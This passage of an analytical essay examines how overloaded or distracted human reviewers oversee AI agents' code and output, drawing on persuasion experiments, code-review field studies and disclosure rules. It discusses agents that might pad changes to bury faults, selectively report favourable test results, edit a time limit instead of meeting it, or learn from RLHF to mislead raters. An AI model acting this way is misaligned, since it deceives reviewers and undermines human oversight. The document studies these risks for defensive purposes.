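*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) varied people's ability to think instead of their motivation. Students listened to a message about university tuition while recording which of four areas of a screen an X flashed in. The X flashed 4, 12 or 20 times a minute, or not at all. The message had either strong arguments or weak ones that students could easily rebut.

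With more distraction, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. When they listed what they had thought while listening, the more distracted students reported fewer objections to the weak message and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one. This suggests that distraction interfered with whichever thoughts the message would otherwise have produced.

Distraction therefore doesn't help every sender. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 percent of strong explanations and 10 percent of weak ones when she thinks them through, but 60 percent of either kind when she judges by appearance. If distraction makes her judge by appearance half the time, she accepts 75 percent of the strong explanations and 35 percent of the weak ones. An agent gains from her distraction if fewer than 62.5 percent of its explanations are strong, and loses if more are. If the agent could make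 its explanations look good enough for her to accept 80 percent by appearance, it would gain as long as fewer than 87.5 percent were strong.

"Strong" here means convincing, not necessarily correct. Researchers usually choose their arguments by asking other people which ones are persuasive. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) objects that defining quality by its effects makes the theory hard to refute. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, the strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and one weak argument cited a friend's father. A careful reader who preferred the strong arguments might have been responding partly to the sources. The experiments don't show whether careful thought would protect a reviewer from an argument that is convincing but false.

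### A failed replication and its repair

Researchers have tried to replicate one of the theory's best-known results on a large scale. The result concerns *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises a 1983 experiment in which students who scored high on this trait favoured a proposed examination more when the arguments for it were strong than when they were weak. Argument strength made less difference to students who scored low.

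*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) tested whether need for cognition changes the influence of argument strength, along with nine other effects, on more than 3,000 people at 20 universities and online. It did not find this effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, attributed this to the procedure. They compared it with one closer to the earlier studies, using a longer message and a fuller questionnaire on need for cognition. The effect appeared only with their procedure.

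Ebersole and colleagues then reran both procedures at nine sites with 1,219 people (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). Luttrell and colleagues' procedure produced the effect again, but it was much smaller. The difference between the two procedures was no longer significant, so it is unclear whether the changes had fixed anything or whether the effect is small and easy to miss. Either way, the differences between careful and careless readers are likely to be modest, and the early experiments, with a few dozen people in each group, probably exaggerated them.

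### Believing first and doubting later

Following Spinoza, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that understanding a statement already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. He contrasted this with the common-sense view, which he attributed to Descartes, that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If rejecting a statement takes effort, distracted people should accept false statements but have no trouble with true ones.

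In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), people learned the supposed meanings of words in a foreign language. After each definition, a screen showed whether it was true or false, and on some trials a tone interrupted them to make them press a button. They later recognised true definitions about as often with an interruption (58 percent) as without one (55 percent), but interruption lowered their success with false definitions from 55 to 35 percent.

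*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) showed practical consequences of the same idea. People read reports of two robberies in which false statements appeared in red. In one report the false statements made the crime seem worse, and in the other they made it seem less serious. People who could concentrate recommended similar sentences for both robberies, about 6 or 7 years. People who also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they made it seem milder, even though they could tell from the colour which statements to ignore.

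Later experiments found exceptions. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) argued that Gilbert's false definitions gave people nothing to remember, because learning that an unfamiliar word does *not* mean "star" tells a person almost nothing about what it does mean. When statements were informative even if false, interrupting people did not make them worse at remembering that the statements were false.

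Knowledge also helps distracted readers reject false claims. *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2009) compared claims that people could easily check against what they knew, such as "soft soap is edible", with claims they knew little about. Interruption made it harder to reject false claims only when people lacked the relevant knowledge. So people do not automatically believe what they understand, but under load they may accept an unfamiliar claim they cannot quickly check.

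In *The Power of the Truth Bias* (2018), Pantazi, Kissine and Klein used crime reports like Gilbert's and found that false statements influenced even people who were not distracted. If a reviewer reads that every caller checks its input and later learns that this is wrong, the claim may still influence her decision.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can easily produce long, detailed answers in a confident tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

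Steyvers and colleagues also varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. This agrees with the result for the students who knew least about the environment. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers can therefore use a cue well if it varies with quality. These results come from question answering with models that are now old, but the effect of length concerns the readers, and a more accurate model would not necessarily change it.

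*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models set up to change their minds. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The most successful methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims.

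The researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of these claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This may be because a model that has to produce many specific facts quickly gets more of them wrong, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. It also doesn't show that people were counting claims instead of thinking about them, since a reader who weighs every fact has more reason to change her mind when she is given more of them. But someone who can't check facts during a conversation has little protection against false claims or against being swayed by the number of claims.

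Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experts in these comparisons did the persuading, so the results don't show how well expert readers would resist.

### Reviewers with training and a stake in being right

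Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most rated their opinion of a policy. A code reviewer instead decides whether particular claims are correct, and can often test them. She also has more reason to think hard about her decision. Chaiken gives jurors as an example of people who should process information carefully, because their verdicts matter to others.

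A personal stake may help experts less than novices, however. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports two experiments in which a stake made people more sensitive to the strength of arguments. In the first, this was true only of people who said they knew little about the topic, and the second reproduced the pattern. People who know a subject may already be paying attention to the arguments, or may use the extra effort to defend their existing views. Raising the penalty for a bad merge could then make an experienced maintainer more certain of her first impression without improving her judgment of the change.

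The evidence that knowledge protects readers is also limited. Wood and colleagues counted the facts students knew and the things they had done for the environment, and the actions predicted their resistance better than the facts did. The students who resisted the longer text might therefore have been committed as well as knowledgeable. Reviewers who know a code base well but have no strong view of a change might be easier to influence than those students. Richter and colleagues' result is better evidence that knowledge itself protects readers, but it covers only claims that people can reject at once from memory, and reviewers have no such memory of code that an agent has just written.

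*Is Justice Blind or Myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) repeated the crime-report test with professional judges, who read statements marked as false. The statements still affected the judges' decisions and their memory of the cases, even though judges have practice at disregarding evidence. The judges had no way to investigate the crime themselves, whereas a code reviewer who doubts a claim can check it, provided she notices that it needs checking.

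## What is known about people who review AI output

Suppose a maintainer skims a 400-line change from an AI agent, misses a fault and approves it. She may have had half as much time to review it as she once did, because her colleagues submit twice as many changes now that agents write them. The agent may have learned in training to write long, polished changes because its raters tended to approve them. Or the agent may have known about the fault and made the change long so that she would miss it.

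The reviewer makes the same mistake in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more reviewers would help with the extra workload, and changing what raters reward would help with habits the agent learned in training. An agent that hid the fault on purpose might also look for a way around any new rule the reviewer adopts. Most of the evidence from real reviewers is about workload.

### A company that doubled its output

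In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

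The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. The figures below are scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

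| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 155 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers divide a fixed capacity among everything in the queue. But an approval without comment isn't necessarily careless. The reviewer may have read the change and found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have made her point. Some of the decline in human review also came from company policy, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

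The thinner review had little visible effect on merges or reverts. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a gradual decline. People only revert faults they have noticed, and none of these measures shows whether the code has become harder to maintain.

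The decline in scrutiny seems to have affected human and AI code alike. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merge.

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report similar pressure outside software, from a panel of business people who use generative AI. A colleague with no expertise in a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that reviewers outside software also approve work when they run out of time.

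### Patent examiners with less time

The company's code, tools and review policy all changed at once, so its data can't isolate the effect of having less time. Patent examiners provide a cleaner test, although no AI was involved. American examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, and each promotion reduces their allotted time by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*.

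Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner does not receive better ones. Some pay raises leave the allotted time unchanged, and promotions don't coincide exactly with years of service, which helps separate the effect of time from the effects of seniority and experience. Examiners at the highest pay grade compared get about half as much time as those at the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this reduction raises grant rates by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

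Patent examiners who had less time for each application after a promotion searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious. Such rejections take time because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to make the case. The additional patents they granted seem to have been worse than average. After the promotions, a smaller share of the inventions they approved also received patents in Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar but the offices spend more on each application.

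Patent examiners err towards approval because the law presumes that an application qualifies. An examiner who hasn't found and written down a reason to reject it must grant the patent. If applicants had to prove their case instead, the same shortage of time might have led to more rejections. Reviewers are in the same position on a software team that merges any change nobody has objected to within two days.

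The same examiners granted more patents when they had less time, even though nobody had made the applications longer or harder. The effect therefore doesn't depend on what applicants intended. The exact figures probably don't apply to code review, where a reviewer may have minutes instead of 19 hours.

### Do reviewers become easier on agents?

Reviewers might also approve more of an agent's work because they have got used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, mostly in 2025. From the first half of each person's record to the second, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

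In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments favours habituation, because a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting their work as closely as before. But a rationally inattentive reviewer also reads less as her trust grows, and approvals need fewer comments than requests for changes. The data therefore fit both growing habituation and reasonable trust in agents that had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code over time.

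Comparisons between human- and agent-written work depend heavily on the choice of repositories. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests received no review, and that people took part in reviewing only 16 percent. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore reflects where agents submit work more than how reviewers treat it.

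In the shared repositories, 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues classified comments by matching patterns in the text. The remaining comments included both brief remarks like "thanks" and detailed criticism. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how closely people oversaw the agents' work.

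*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submit many pull requests. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before there were signs of AI use.

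Some evidence suggests instead that reviewers are more cautious with AI-generated code. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. Most respondents to the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they trusted AI-authored pull requests less at first. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers could start out suspicious and relax with experience, but no study follows the same people from distrust to routine approval.

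### Approving an agent's next action

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests and suggests that manual review can become habitual. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the requests were harmless. Measuring scrutiny requires planting dangerous requests and counting how many of them users reject.

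Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands, according to the vendor blog Hyrax. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to support its own product, and Hyrax's account is second-hand.

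If these figures are right, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in the session, people let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made them good reviewers. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, but a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach.

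*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected each action separately let through about 40 percent of those seven, even though 18 prompts should not overload a reviewer.

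Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60 percent of the actions that went too far. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of what they were asked about. Of the 148 actions that went too far and were carried out, people had approved 133.

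If people approved too much mainly because they saw too many prompts, the second group should have done better. Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless. Some participants may also have been happy with an action they hadn't asked for.

A reviewer can read an approval prompt with full attention and still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do anything. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to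 estimate how often prompts prevent damage.

The idea that a system could become less safe by asking a reviewer to check more actions comes mainly from a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. An automatic guard allows some actions and escalates the others to her. The share of harmful actions that got through was 42 percent when the guard escalated 64 percent of all actions, and 57 percent when it escalated everything.

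Turan's result is based on a simulated reviewer and 125 actions, and it follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The formula gives an average reliability of about 65 percent over 80 reviews (64 percent of the actions), but only 48 percent over all 125. If Turan had assumed a reviewer who never tired, escalating everything would have been best. The testers in Anthropic's reported experiment were much less reliable than the simulated reviewer, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands when fresh. For people like them, showing fewer prompts could raise the share caught to only about 17 percent.

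### A correct answer by the wrong method

An agent's answer may be short while the record of how it got there is very long. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names, and a reviewer would have had to read 7,230 words to check their steps.

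Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted error and the researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

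In this case the important information was in the working, so a reviewer who read only the output could not have found it. Adding the full log would have disclosed it but might not have helped her much. Another error the researchers described was harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

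These are a few cases from one laboratory, whose researchers were looking for the agents' failures, so we can't tell from them how often a busy scientist would miss such failures. They show how volume and complexity can lead a reviewer to miss a failure even when no one intended that. The single fly was a shortcut, and Passi and Singh give no sign that the agent chose it to deceive anyone.

### What raters teach a model

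Training could produce the same habits without the model planning them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and the language model then learns to score highly on it. The language model can therefore learn to exploit any weakness in the raters' judgement.

Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's changes are faulty, and that it can describe its changes in a plain style or a long one. Raters catch 80 percent of the faults behind plain descriptions but only 40 percent of those behind long ones. They approve 76 percent of the changes with plain descriptions and 88 percent of those with long descriptions, so training favours long descriptions. The number of faulty changes approved rises from 6 to 18 per 100 changes. The agent doesn't need to know which changes are faulty, because it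 writes long descriptions for all of them.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this kind of pressure in early models. When the researchers trained models on three sets of preferences, the reward rose largely because the answers got longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. Longer answers can be more useful, so these results do not prove that the extra length misled anyone.

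In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured how often people approve wrong answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After training on feedback, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems. Some of the wrong programs had become harder to read but still passed the simple tests people wrote.

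Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed that result. They reviewed the code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The incentive in the worked example still exists, but it is less certain how strongly ordinary training produces it.

Training can also make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. People with limited time became more accurate at judging its solutions. Models trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found harder to assess, even though the training did not reward obscurity. The checkable solutions were somewhat less accurate.

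These experiments used models that are now old. In more recent experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training for persuasion tended to make claims less accurate. But the researchers intended to make those models persuasive, which is different from persuasiveness arising as a side effect of ordinary training.

Evidence from newer coding agents is less direct. After the company's target took effect, AI-authored pull requests in He and colleagues' data changed about 56 percent more lines than others. Training on raters' preferences might explain the difference, but developers may also have given agents larger tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same tasks to versions of one model from before and after training on human approval, and have real reviewers judge the results.

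### Would an AI overload a reviewer on purpose?

The field studies and experiments on reviewers record how much agents submitted and what people did with it, but not whether an agent knew of a fault or adjusted its output to the reviewer. They were not designed to detect deliberate overload, so they neither provide evidence that an AI system has overloaded a reviewer on purpose nor rule it out.

Researchers could test whether an agent writes at length to hide faults by giving it a change with a fault they know about and varying what it is told about the reviewer. If told that she has only five minutes, an agent trying to help her should write less and put the fault first, while one that writes at length out of habit would write as much as before. An agent trying to hide the fault would have reason to write more if she approves by default, and even more if it knows about the fault. Habit and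 concealment can produce equally long submissions, but only concealment would make the length depend on her limits in this way.

Even if a study clearly showed that an agent writes more for hurried reviewers, that would not prove the agent had worked out why this works. Training could have taught it to do so because writing more had won approval before. The difference may matter little to the reviewer, since the agent exploits her lack of time either way. But someone trying to fix the problem would want to know whether the agent would find a new method once the old one stopped working.

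In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' guessing game, most models' messages were easy to decode, which is weak evidence that models don't use sophisticated strategies by default. However, hiding a fault in a large change may be easier than finding the best coarse message in that game, and an agent may be more capable at work it was trained to do.

An agent can also bypass a control without trying to influence a person. Passi and Singh describe an early test of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. This isn't evidence that the system was trying to tire or confuse anyone reviewing its work.

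*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene as a separate failure from agents evading monitoring. It uses "planning" and "colluding" to describe an agent's pattern of behaviour and its effects, not human-like intent. The five-minute test also focuses on behaviour, by looking at how the agent's output changes. Asking the agent why it wrote so much would be less reliable, since Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

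## Length limits and plain-language rules

A *simplification requirement* is a rule that limits the quantity or complexity of a submission, or prescribes its form, so that the reviewer can process it. It may cap the length, fix the format, require plain language, or limit the complexity of the work under review, for example by restricting how many files one change may touch. An organisation can apply such a rule without knowing why an agent writes so much or showing that the agent meant to hide something.

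### Caps on length

A length cap makes it harder to bury a material item among irrelevant ones. In the earlier example, 20 percent of work was unsound and the reviewer read ten of 200 items. A cap of 20 items would raise her payoff from 0.23 to 0.50, and a cap of ten would raise it to 0.80.

These gains depend on a duty to include the material item. If the agent may drop whatever it likes to meet the cap, it will drop that one. The reviewer then approves everything and gets 0.20, slightly less than with no cap. Even an honest agent may have to leave out material items. If a change has 15 and the cap is ten, the agent has to guess which five matter least to her.

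Courts have long limited the length of filings. In the American federal appeals courts, Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limits a party's main brief to 30 pages or, if the lawyer certifies a word count, 13,000 words. The rule also sets margins, line spacing and a minimum type size, so lawyers can't comply by squeezing more onto each page.

Length limits on court briefs are fairly safe because the other side also files a brief and has every reason to point out what the first one omits. Judges can also check the trial record. A reviewer of a pull request normally hears only from the agent trying to get it merged, so under a similar limit there would usually be no opponent to point out what the agent left out.

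### Choosing from a larger pool

A sender with more true evidence than it has room to present will choose the most favorable. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study a party that can verifiably disclose only some of its information. They show that, under certain circumstances, rules that limit its choice of what to disclose make disclosures more informative and improve decisions.

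Suppose 40 percent of changes are sound, the reviewer has the usual payoffs, and she has time to look at one test result. Sound changes pass an ordinary test 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 30 percent, independently for each test. If a rule specifies the test in advance, she approves after a pass and averages 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14 per change.

If the agent can run two such tests and choose which result to show, it shows a pass unless both fail. The reviewer then sees a pass for 96 percent of sound changes and 51 percent of unsound ones, and her payoff falls to 0.08. With four tests, 76 percent of unsound changes pass at least one. Even after seeing a pass, she puts the probability that the change is sound at only 0.47, so she rejects every change.

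The result is different for a hard test that only half of sound changes and 5 percent of unsound changes pass.

| Results the agent can choose from | Reviewer's payoff, ordinary tests | Reviewer's payoff, hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the rule names the test) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 |

Many sound changes fail any given hard test, so letting the agent choose which of a few results to report helps it show that they are sound. Unsound changes rarely pass even one of three tests, but most pass at least one of 20. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs to know roughly how often bad work passes a test by luck.

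Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this kind of choice on 414 students. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew lettered balls from it. In red urns, 45 percent of the balls were A's, compared with 10 percent in yellow urns. The sender could show the receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the session. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher that likelihood was. Both knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

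The table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer, which would be 1 if receivers always knew the colour.

| Most balls the sender could show | No spare balls | Chosen from 10 | Chosen from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

When senders could show three balls, receivers knew far less if the senders chose from a pool of 50 than if they had only three. But a rule that cut the pool from ten balls to three would have made a perfectly rational receiver do worse (0.73 instead of 0.82), because the senders' choices among ten balls carried information. When senders could show only one ball, the differences between pools were in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

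The same figures show that raising the limit from one ball to three helped receivers a great deal when the sender had ten balls but made no significant difference when the sender had 50. An agent that can generate 50 test results in a morning is closer to the second case, and a longer report won't solve the problem if the agent still chooses what goes into it.

Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not enough. Their average answer after seeing a single A fell from 82 percent, when it was the sender's only ball, to 64 percent when the sender had 50. Yet 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5 percent of the time, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball gives the receiver almost no information. Outside the laboratory, a reader may not even know the size of the pool.

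When the urn was yellow, a minority of senders held back the A's that would have misled the receiver, although this lowered their earnings. Restricting choice has a drawback with senders like these, because it also stops a well-meaning agent from picking the result that best represents its work.

### Fixed formats

Naming the test in advance amounts to using a form with one field. A longer form can set where each kind of fact goes, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it and the agent can't choose the order.

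Suppose again that 20 percent of work is unsound and the reviewer loses 3 each time she approves unsound work. A form has ten fields, she has time to read them all, and they cover the faults behind 90 percent of unsound work. Her payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.74, close to the 0.80 she would get if she saw every material item.

The form reveals none of the other 10 percent, because it has no field for those faults. That share may grow if training rewards approval and reviewers reject whatever looks bad on the form, because the agent will then learn to avoid the listed faults but not the unlisted ones. If unlisted faults came to account for half of the unsound work and the total amount stayed the same, her payoff would fall to 0.50. A field for "anything else that might change your decision" would let an honest agent report these faults, but an agent that wants approval could leave it blank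 or fill it with trivia.

Farina and colleagues discuss compressed formats, such as nutrition labels and letter-grade bond ratings, for readers who can't take in more evidence. They point out that compression loses information and that somebody must be able to verify the result. A "low risk" label on a pull request would save the maintainer a lot of reading, but if the agent assigned the label, she couldn't check it, though she could have partly checked the longer claim it replaced.

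### The American plain-English rule

In a 1997 speech quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that "more disclosure does not always mean better disclosure". The following year, the SEC adopted Rule 421(d), which requires companies to use plain English in the cover pages, summary and risk section of a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to potential buyers. The rule calls for short sentences, everyday words, the active voice and no legal jargon.

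In his preface to the SEC's handbook on plain language, part of which Aghamolla and Smith reprint, the investor Warren Buffett gives several possible reasons why he often can't follow company documents. He may lack the technical knowledge, the writer may not understand the subject, or the company may not want him to understand something it has to mention. A plain-language rule probably helps most when the writer is confused, because he has to work out what he means before he can say it simply. A company with something to hide can obey the rule by writing clear sentences that commit it to very little.

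Plain wording can also lose precision that a specialist would use, as in the earlier example of the formal proof. A rule can require a plain explanation and still allow a technical one after it, though this makes the text longer.

It is hard to say how much the SEC's plain-English rule achieved. *Regulation and financial disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) examined filings from 1994 to 2009 for changes in managers' writing style, including filings for which the SEC only encouraged plain English. A study of style can test whether companies complied, but shorter sentences may not help investors understand more.

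Style is also hard to score. The SEC once considered using the fog index to find badly written documents, according to Loughran and McDonald's *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014). The index adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and multiplies the sum by 0.4. The result is supposed to be the years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text.

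Four of the eight words in "Management expects the company to open another factory" have three syllables, so the sentence scores 23 on the Fog index, which implies that it is too hard for most people with a doctorate. "The note pays par less the put if the cap is hit" scores under 5, but few people outside finance could explain it. Loughran and McDonald conclude that the index suits business writing poorly, and they propose measuring readability by the file size of an annual report instead, which is a measure of volume.

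An agent could easily learn to satisfy a readability formula. If a team rejected descriptions with a fog index above 12, the agent could split its sentences and replace long, familiar words with short, obscure ones. Asking a few readers to explain the description in their own words would be a better but slower test.

### A shorter prospectus

Many American mutual funds used to send buyers prospectuses that could run to hundreds of pages. The SEC proposed in 2007, and later adopted, a two- to four-page alternative called the Summary Prospectus, which lists a fund's goals, fees, risks and past returns. The SEC expected the shorter document to help investors make better-informed decisions.

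Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 Harvard administrative, clerical and technical staff. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers paid each participant 0.1 percent of the later value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100. One group received only the full prospectuses, a second received only the short ones, and a third received the short ones and could ask for the full ones. Few people in the third group asked for them.

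Participants with the short documents spent less time on the decision, but the funds they chose did not differ statistically in fees or past returns from those the other participants chose. Many of the funds charged a *load*, a one-off fee for buying or selling, which matters most to people who will sell soon. Participants whose investment lasted only a month should have avoided loads almost regardless of a fund's other features, but whichever document they had, they chose portfolios whose loads were on average two percentage points higher than necessary. This would have made sense only if they expected those portfolios to earn about 24 percentage points more per year, before loads, than the ones with the lowest loads.

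The short prospectus listed the fees, so these participants did not have to find them in a long document. Beshears and colleagues suggest that participants overlooked the loads or misunderstood them. They may instead not have cared enough, since two percent of a $100 payment is only $2. A person with much more at stake might have worked out what a load was.

An earlier study by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano, which Beshears and colleagues discuss, found that summary information did affect people's attitudes to funds. Its summaries were much briefer and compared each fund with similar ones. However, the funds were fictional, and participants stated their intentions instead of investing for money. The comparison with similar funds may explain the effect. A maintainer who reads "12 tests skipped" learns more if the form also shows that similar changes skip two.

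Saving time is useful even when it doesn't improve the decision. A reviewer with a long queue could use the time to review other changes, and there was no sign in the experiment that reading less led people to make worse choices. But a team whose reviewers keep missing the same kind of fault has little reason to expect that shortening its submissions will be enough to fix the problem.

### Limits on the thing itself

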